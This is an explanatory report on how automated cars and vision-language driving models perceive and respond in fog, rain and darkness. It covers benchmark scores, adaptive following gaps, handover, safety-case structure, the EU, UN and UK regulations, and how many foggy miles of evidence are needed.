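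ObsDriveBench, from Yan and colleagues, asks vision-language models multiple-choice questions about real drives in fog, rain, sleet and snow. The models receive the camera image along with lidar and radar data drawn as pictures from above. Some questions ask whether a particular sensor can observe an object fully, partly or not at all. Others ask for a suitable action when visibility is poor, or whether a proposed path is safe. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

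| Model | What a sensor can observe | Cautious action | Safety of a path |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.6 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 54.5 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3VL-32B | 34.2 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 12.2 | 99.6 | 42.5 |
| ObsDrive-RL | 66.3 | 99.4 | 99.0 |

Random guessing among three levels of observability would score about 33%, so most of these models had only a limited ability to judge what each sensor could observe. Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, scored so far below chance that it may have misunderstood the task. ObsDrive-RL, which Yan and colleagues trained on such questions, did best, so training can improve this ability. The newest model tested from outside the team dates from February 2026, and later ones may do better.

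The high scores for cautious action are weak evidence that a model recognises particular dangers, because one that always picked the most cautious answer would probably score well too. Yan and colleagues also state that correct answers do not amount to good closed-loop driving. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a related gap in driving models that can reason in words. When the experimenters placed a stationary vehicle in the path of one such model in 24 simulated scenes, front collisions rose from about 25% of runs to about 80%. The model kept replanning as it approached the vehicle, but usually still crashed.

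### False alarms and missed alarms

A warning system that reacts to weaker evidence misses fewer real problems but raises more false alarms. Suppose visibility is too poor in one hour out of every hundred, and the system raises an alarm in 95% of the bad minutes and 2% of the good ones. Over those hundred hours, it raises correct alarms in 57 minutes and false alarms in 119, so about two-thirds of its alarms are false.

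False alarms may be acceptable if they only make the car slow down a little, but not if each one makes it stop at the roadside. A sensible design slows the car on weak evidence that it can't see well enough and stops it only on strong evidence. Software can also ignore perception failures that don't matter to the car's path. For example, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* treats a missed object as hazardous only if it lies in a defined region of interest.

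*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* measures a similar trade-off in the detector. It lowers the confidence threshold separately for each type of weather until the detector misses no more than 20% of objects. This produced between 1.6 and 117 false detections per image, depending on the conditions. No planner could drive sensibly with 117 false detections in every image, so in the worst conditions lowering the threshold cannot replace slowing down.

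### Slowing down and keeping a longer gap

In the earlier fog example, doubling b from 0.03 to 0.06 halves the detection range from 50 to 25 metres and lowers the highest safe speed from 78 to 53 km/h, which adds about 22 seconds to each kilometre. A driving model may not learn to slow down like this. *GSRAIN* (2026) adds simulated rain to rebuilt street scenes. In a closed-loop test, the driving system generally went faster in rain than in clear weather and hit a vehicle that cut in front of it. It avoided that collision in clear weather and in the lightest rain.

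*VLM-CASE* has the most relevant closed-loop results. Its vision-language model classifies the weather, light and road surface, and the software converts the first two into a visibility score o between 0 and 1. The car then adds this distance to its normal following gap:

extra gap = (d₀ + τ·v)·(1 − o)^α

Here v is the car's speed, and d₀, τ and α are fixed settings. When the car followed a vehicle moving at constant speed, the average gap grew from 24 metres on a clear day to 41 in fog and 48 on an unlit night. The car still kept pace with the vehicle ahead, so the longer gap barely reduced its progress. However, controllers that did not adapt also completed all these runs.

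In a harder test, the vehicle ahead braked sharply on a wet road on a rainy night. Adapting only to visibility raised the average minimum time to collision from 2.7 to 4.6 seconds, but the number of successful runs rose only from 17 to 18 out of 18. On snow, adapting to visibility did not change the number of successful runs, while adapting to friction raised it from 9 to 18.

The adaptive car's loss of speed was clearest on snow with no vehicle ahead, where it averaged 44 km/h, compared with 59 km/h on a dry road. It completed all 18 runs on snow, while a controller that did not adapt completed only 6. The lower speed was worthwhile, but the car was adapting to grip rather than visibility.

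The visibility rule applies only to vehicles that the system has already detected. If fog completely hides a stopped lorry, the rule has no following gap to lengthen, so the car continues at its normal speed. A speed limit based directly on measured visibility would slow the car even if it had not detected the lorry. The warning can also be slow, because the language model starts a new assessment every two seconds and takes 1.2 seconds to finish it. A car at 90 km/h could therefore travel about 80 metres into fog before it responds.

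Tests in which the car brakes whenever a monitor raises an alarm often report large reductions in collisions. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), such braking cut the collision rate on NeuroNCAP from 63.9% to 23.7%. But every NeuroNCAP scenario puts another vehicle on a collision course, so a car that braked at random might also avoid some crashes. *Dual Stress* (2026), a study of simulated navigation, acknowledges this problem. Full braking from the moment of an alarm prevented 82 of 85 collisions, but the study had not yet tested the same braking at times without an alarm.

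A car can also account for perception errors without stopping. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses data on past errors to correct what the controller receives. In 54 CARLA scenarios, the uncorrected system finished 9 safely and the corrected one finished 42. The 12 failures involved errors outside the range the method had learned from its data, which is a serious limitation in unfamiliar weather.

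*Implicit Dual-Control for Visibility-Aware Navigation in Unstructured Environments* (2025) is a better model for reporting results, because it gives both collisions and travel time. Most runs of a controller that ignored hidden areas ended in a collision. A cautious controller was much safer than that one. It took 2.5% longer in an alley and 9.1% longer off-road than a controller that knew in advance what the hidden areas contained. In these tests, obstacles rather than fog blocked the view. No published closed-loop test appears to report both collisions and travel time for a car that sets its speed by measured fog density.

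### Handing over or stopping

A car with several sensors can also rely more on those that still work. VG-SAF does this with cameras and lidar in simulation, and *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) proposes shifting from lidar to radar when airborne particles make lidar unreliable. If conditions fall outside the operational design domain, the car has to hand control to a driver or make a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

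Drivers can take much longer to respond to a handover than the 2.5 seconds assumed in the earlier table. Vassilev and colleagues cite reaction times of up to 8 seconds when an automated system disengages. At 72 km/h the car covers 160 metres in 8 seconds, well beyond the visibility in moderate fog. A handover request triggered by an obstacle would therefore come too late, as NHTSA found with Tesla's alerts.

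The car has to stay safe until the driver has taken over, so it should start slowing when it makes the request. Gentle braking at 2 m/s² for 8 seconds would slow it from 72 to 14 km/h, and it would travel 96 metres instead of the 160 metres it would cover without braking. However, a car at 14 km/h on a foggy motorway could be hit from behind. If the car made the request earlier, it could slow down less.

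Whether a handover helps also depends on why the car cannot see well. If mud covers a camera, the driver may still have a clear view through the windscreen. In dense fog, the driver may see no farther than the camera and must also take control at short notice.

A driverless car has nobody to take over. It can stop in its lane, but in fog other drivers notice it late. Pulling off the road is safer, though the car has to find a suitable place and reach it with impaired sensors. A car that begins this manoeuvre when visibility drops to 150 metres has more places to choose from than one that waits until visibility is 50 metres.

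## What must a safety case for driving at all hours show?

A developer who makes a driverless car pull over when visibility drops to 150 metres has to justify that limit by showing that the car is safe enough just above it and can detect when visibility falls below it. The developer sets out this justification in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions.

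A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for pedestrians at night". Evidence for it might be 300 test runs on a dark track in which the car stopped for a dummy. The case also needs an argument that the evidence supports the claim, in this example that a dummy on a track is a fair substitute for people on unlit streets.

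### A short case for a city shuttle

The city shuttle described earlier drives on mapped streets at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not snow, with visibility above 150 metres. Suppose that its developer counts the risk as acceptable if the shuttle has fewer than one crash per 500,000 miles in each of these conditions. A short safety case could then look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What could defeat it |
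|---|---|---|
| The risk is acceptable throughout the domain | The four claims below | A condition that nobody listed |
| The shuttle detects road users far enough away to stop | Detection ranges measured in each condition | Tests that used only easily visible pedestrians |
| Detecting them at that range is enough to avoid crashes | Closed-loop tests with perception that only just meets the requirement | Flickering detections, phantoms, planner mistakes |
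| The shuttle recognises when it is leaving the domain and responds safely | Tests with measured fog | Fog that thickens within seconds |
| The shuttle performs on the road as the case predicts | Fleet data, separated by condition | Misses that leave no record |

The perception requirement comes from the stopping distance. Because the domain includes rain, the developer has to assume wet-road braking of about 3 m/s². With half a second of delay, the shuttle needs 39 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If its tracker takes another 0.3 seconds to confirm an object, the stopping distance rises to 43 metres.

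The improved detector from the fog example needs 44% of the clear-air contrast to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes. At a visibility of 150 metres, the attenuation coefficient b is 0.02 per metre, so the detector's range is ln(1/0.44)/0.02, or about 41 metres, which is 2 metres short of the requirement. The developer could limit the shuttle to 48 km/h in the thickest permitted fog, raise the minimum permitted visibility to 160 metres, or improve the detector. The calculation lets the developer compare these options, and here the lower speed has almost no drawback.

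The fog model applies only in daylight because one of its assumptions generally fails at night, so the developer has to measure the night range separately. The measurements also apply only to the detector that was tested, as the maps by Li and colleagues showed. A developer who replaces the detector therefore needs new evidence, even if the new detector scores higher in clear weather.

### From perception evidence to driving evidence

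The claim that sufficient detection range leads to safe driving is the hardest to support. The stopping formula doesn't establish this claim, because it assumes the object stays detected and the planner brakes immediately. Evidence from simulators and real vehicles gives good reason to doubt both assumptions. Cars have crashed because detections flickered, and planners with perfect information have driven into blocked lanes.

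Besides range, the perception requirement should therefore limit the longest gap in detection, the error in position and speed, and the rate of phantom obstacles. The developer can then feed the planner artificial object lists that only just meet these limits and test it in a closed loop. If the shuttle still avoids collisions, perception that meets the requirement is probably good enough in the situations tested. Testing with typical perception errors would be weaker, because it would leave out the worst performance the requirement permits.

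This test still uses artificial perception, so the developer also needs to drive the complete shuttle in real darkness and fog on a track. The developer should compare the shuttle's behaviour with the safety case's predictions as well as count collisions. If the case predicts that the shuttle will start braking 43 metres from a dummy and it starts at 36, something in the argument is wrong, even if the shuttle stopped in time because the road happened to be dry.

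An end-to-end model may have no object list for the developer to add errors to. The developer can perturb the sensor data instead, but that makes it harder to tell how close perception is to its limit, so the safety case depends more on driving the complete system. Regulators are only beginning to address this problem. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, Japan proposed in October 2026 that UN experts identify the issues specific to end-to-end systems, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and then consider amendments. Japan's concerns include how hard it is to reproduce such a system's behaviour and to find the root cause of a crash.

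### Leaving the domain and checking the case on the road

The shuttle also has to respond safely when conditions fall outside its domain. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require the system to anticipate when it will leave its domain and to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre at the boundary. During the manoeuvre, the vehicle should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stop in the safest possible place.

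A sudden fog bank is difficult to anticipate. Suppose visibility drops from 150 to 50 metres as the shuttle enters one. The shuttle can then detect the pedestrian in dark clothes from only about 14 metres away, and the highest safe speed for that range on a wet road is 25 km/h. If the monitoring software takes two seconds to detect the fog and the shuttle then brakes at 3 m/s², it travels 52 metres before it is slow enough, and the claim about detection range is false for that whole distance.

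The safety case has to estimate the risk during those seconds. If a shuttle enters such a fog bank once every 1,000 miles, and a pedestrian is in its path on one of every 10,000 entries, this adds about one crash per 10 million miles. That would be acceptable if both rates were right, but both need evidence. The developer could lower the risk by warning each shuttle about fog that others have already encountered.

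After release, the fleet can test the predictions. A missed object goes unnoticed at the time, but if a shuttle first detects a parked car at 20 metres, the car was almost certainly there when the shuttle was 60 metres away. Software can use such cases to measure detection range in ordinary traffic and compare it with the 43-metre requirement. This would reveal a decline in detection range long before the crash rate did, though it would leave out objects the shuttle never detected.

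### What the technical standards ask for

ISO 21448, a safety standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A camera that records a grey blur in fog is working as designed, so the older standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, doesn't address the danger. Under ISO 21448, fog or low sun is a triggering condition if it can turn a limitation of the system into hazardous behaviour. The developer has to identify such conditions, set criteria for acceptable risk, and test whether the system meets them.

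ISO 21448 also distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. A developer can test a known scenario, such as a pedestrian in fog, and change the system or restrict its use. An unknown scenario might be a combination of wet road, low sun and reflective clothing that nobody has considered. The developer has to search for such scenarios through varied driving and simulation, then argue that the remaining risk is low. The standard does not specify a detection range for fog or a universal number of test miles.

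UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety case. It requires claims, arguments and evidence, and lists many topics that a developer must consider or justify leaving out. It also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements, such as the shuttle's detection range in traffic, that can reveal after release that an assumption in the case is wrong. A developer can meet UL 4600 with many different designs, so how demanding the standard is depends on the people who assess the argument.

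ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. For the shuttle's detector, the developer would have to specify what the training and test data must cover, show that they cover it, and explain how errors in the network could contribute to a hazard. A dataset with 10,000 night images and 10,000 fog images might contain no foggy nights. If the developer fills that gap with synthetic images, they have to explain in the safety case why a network that works on those images should also work in real fog.

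### The UN regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved two regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes them as the first global regulations for such systems. There are two because countries approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

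Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The countries in the agreement have six months to object, under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The draft global regulation also requires each vehicle to record safety-relevant data on the driving system's performance, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

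The draft global regulation leaves most decisions about visibility to the manufacturer. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that a manufacturer must describe the weather and lighting in its operational design domain. The system must detect and respond to relevant objects within that domain, but the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. The shuttle's developer could therefore choose a visibility limit of 150 metres or 50 metres, if the safety case supports it.

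This flexibility is reasonable, because a slow shuttle and a motorway lorry need very different detection ranges, but two authorities could reach different decisions on the same evidence. Guidance should reduce this risk, but UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) was still a draft in mid-2026. A British working paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises also found that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. Another raised open questions about what should happen after a vehicle leaves its domain.

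The global regulation doesn't automatically change US law. In its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked the public about the draft, including whether it conflicts with US standards. The agency is separately updating its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

### European and British rules

The EU has had binding rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Regulation 2022/1426 requires the system to recognise rain, snow, fog, mist, light intensity and the time of day when these are conditions of its operational design domain. The regulation defines operational safety partly as the absence of unreasonable risk from missed or false detections and from disturbances such as fog and sunlight. ISO 21448 addresses similar risks.

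The adopted list of conditions includes "Fog, mist" without a distance. An earlier working draft by the European Commission (2021) listed the minimum range of vision necessary in fog and the maximum rainfall among the conditions to specify. A developer would still do well to state both, because a car can't reliably detect that it has left a domain whose limits aren't given as numbers.

Some requirements are much more specific. In towns and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. It must also avoid pedestrians who start to cross, and vehicles that cut in, if they do so early enough before the collision would happen. For most vehicles closing at 60 km/h, that means at least 1.64 seconds before. The European Commission adds that these limits apply "independently of environmental conditions".

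That addition is hard to meet on a very wet road, because the 1.64 seconds assume braking at 6 m/s², which few cars can reach there. At 3 m/s², the car would need about 3 seconds. Driving more slowly doesn't help, because the regulation's time limit shrinks with speed too. The developer would have to rely on steering, exclude such slippery roads from the domain, or justify different parameters, which the regulation allows. The requirement applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The clause doesn't specify whether "visible" means visible to the sensors or to a person, and in fog that could determine whether the car complied.

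For most uses, the rules still limit each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited registrations possible only for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances a vehicle may drive itself, so it could include a visibility limit, though the Act itself does not. In 2025, the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

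Using a careful driver as the benchmark matters in fog because many ordinary drivers go too fast. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to be able to stop well within the distance they can see to be clear, which is the stopping condition in words. A shuttle that only matched the average driver's speed in fog could fail that condition.

### A developer's published framework

Aurora, a US company that operates driverless lorries, published a safety case framework in 2021. Its top claim is that Aurora's vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The claims beneath it cover normal operation, faults, continuous improvement, misuse and unavoidable events, and the company's trustworthiness. Fog and darkness belong mainly under normal operation because they are not faults in the vehicle.

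Aurora's framework is a good template because it connects driving ability to faults, company procedures and learning after release. But it sets out the claims without the evidence for them. It shows that Aurora has to support a claim about driving at night, but not how far away its lorries detect a pedestrian at night or how many tests support that figure.

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, by day and in good weather, and added night driving that summer. Adding conditions one at a time is sensible because it limits the new evidence needed at each step. Waymo's account of its winter driving mentions a safety framework that its service must satisfy, but gives no pass criteria. Neither company's public account has enough detail for a reader to check whether gains in perception carry over to driving in fog.

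### How many foggy miles are enough?

The most direct evidence would be a low crash rate in fog. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of none in n miles is exp(−r·n). Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show with 95% confidence that it has fewer than one crash per 500,000 foggy miles, a shuttle fleet would have to drive 1.5 million foggy miles without a crash. If 1% of its miles are in fog, that takes 150 million miles of driving in total. Showing the same for foggy nights alone would take 500 million miles if 30% of the foggy miles are at night.

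A single crash raises the required distance from 1.5 million to about 2.4 million foggy miles, and good systems will often have one. A shuttle that crashes once per million foggy miles is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 1.5 million without a crash. Even a shuttle ten times as safe as required would crash at least once in that distance about a quarter of the time.

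The EU's small-series limit would allow a fleet of 1,500 shuttles. If each drove 30,000 miles a year, the fleet would cover 450,000 foggy miles a year and take more than three years to reach 1.5 million. The developer will update the software many times in that period. Each update could invalidate some of the earlier miles as evidence, and an update to the detector could invalidate most of them.

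Deaths are rarer still, and the EU regulation gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for introducing such vehicles. To support that rate from driving records alone, a developer would need 30 million hours without a death. Showing it separately for fog would take 3 billion hours of driving overall if fog makes up 1% of them. Nobody can do this before release, so a safety case for driving in fog has to rely on indirect evidence.

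### Staged tests, simulation and near misses

Staged tests require fewer miles because they leave out the uneventful ones. Suppose a shuttle has to brake for a hazard once every 1,000 foggy miles. To have fewer than one crash per 500,000 miles, it has to fail in fewer than one of every 500 encounters. By the same rule of three, 1,500 encounters without a failure would support this, and a team could stage them on a track in weeks or months instead of driving 1.5 million miles.

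Estimating the crash rate from staged encounters depends on two assumptions. The assumed rate of real encounters must be right, since twice as many hazards would mean twice as many crashes. The staged encounters must also be as varied as real ones. If the team runs 15 set-ups 100 times each, it learns a lot about those 15 but little about others. The car could avoid a dummy in a grey coat every time and still hit a child who steps out from behind a parked van.

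A simulator can run millions of encounters with different pedestrians, fog densities and streets. More runs reduce the statistical error, but they don't correct errors in the simulator itself, such as simulated fog that doesn't affect the lidar data. Sidley reports that the draft UN rules therefore require manufacturers to show that their simulation tools are credible.

Detection distance and braking point are better than crash counts for checking a simulator against track tests, because every run produces a value for each. If the simulated shuttle detects the dummy at 50 metres and the real shuttle detects it at 40, a few dozen runs can reveal the problem. Crash counts could easily miss a large error. Suppose the simulator predicts one failure in 5,000 encounters, and the team stages 300 on a track without a failure. A real failure rate of one in 200, which is 25 times the prediction, would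 produce that result 22% of the time.

Precursor events, such as near misses and very late braking, are more common than crashes. In another working paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well two indicators separated crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832.

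These are good results for recognising danger, but a safety case must also convert near misses into a crash rate. If a fleet has 20 near misses in 500,000 foggy miles and there is usually one crash for every 100 near misses, the expected number of crashes is 0.2. If there is one crash for every 10 near misses in fog, the expected number is 2. The ratio could well be worse in fog, because a car that detects a stopped lorry late has less room to avoid hitting it. A car that never detects the lorry won't brake for it, and if the car narrowly misses the lorry, its log may not record the near miss.

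The three methods can support each other because their errors have different causes. A developer could use simulation to find the worst conditions, staged tests to check them, and fleet data to estimate how often they occur. All three would still be wrong about a hazard that none of them included, so the developer should start with a small fleet and a narrow domain.

### When the average hides the fog

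A developer who argues from the overall crash rate alone could overlook a much higher rate in fog. Suppose that human drivers have 1 crash per million miles in clear weather and 2 in fog, while an automated car has 0.5 in clear weather and 10 in fog. If 1% of miles are driven in fog, the overall rates are 1.01 for people and about 0.6 for the car. The car then has 41% fewer crashes per mile overall, but five times as many in fog.

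The developer's argument has some merit, since replacing human drivers with this car in all weather would reduce the total number of crashes. But if the car stayed parked in fog and people drove those miles themselves, the combined rate would fall further, to about 0.52. The car's good record in clear weather therefore doesn't justify driving it in fog. People who have to walk along foggy roads would also bear most of the added risk, while the benefits would go mainly to others.

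The EU regulation can support judging risk either in aggregate or in each condition. Its indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ is an "aggregated" criterion, but its definition of unreasonable risk compares the vehicle with manual driving in comparable "situations" within the domain. If "situations" include fog and darkness, the developer would have to justify the vehicle's safety in each.

Dividing a driving record into ever narrower conditions would eventually make approval impossible, because none would have enough miles. For example, a developer may never record enough driving on foggy nights on wet roads near schools to estimate a useful crash rate. The developer should choose the conditions before looking at the results, and separate those in which there is a physical reason to expect worse performance. Fog, darkness and glare qualify because each affects the sensors differently. For narrower combinations,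 the case can rely on measured detection range and staged closed-loop tests, with a lower driving speed where the evidence is limited.
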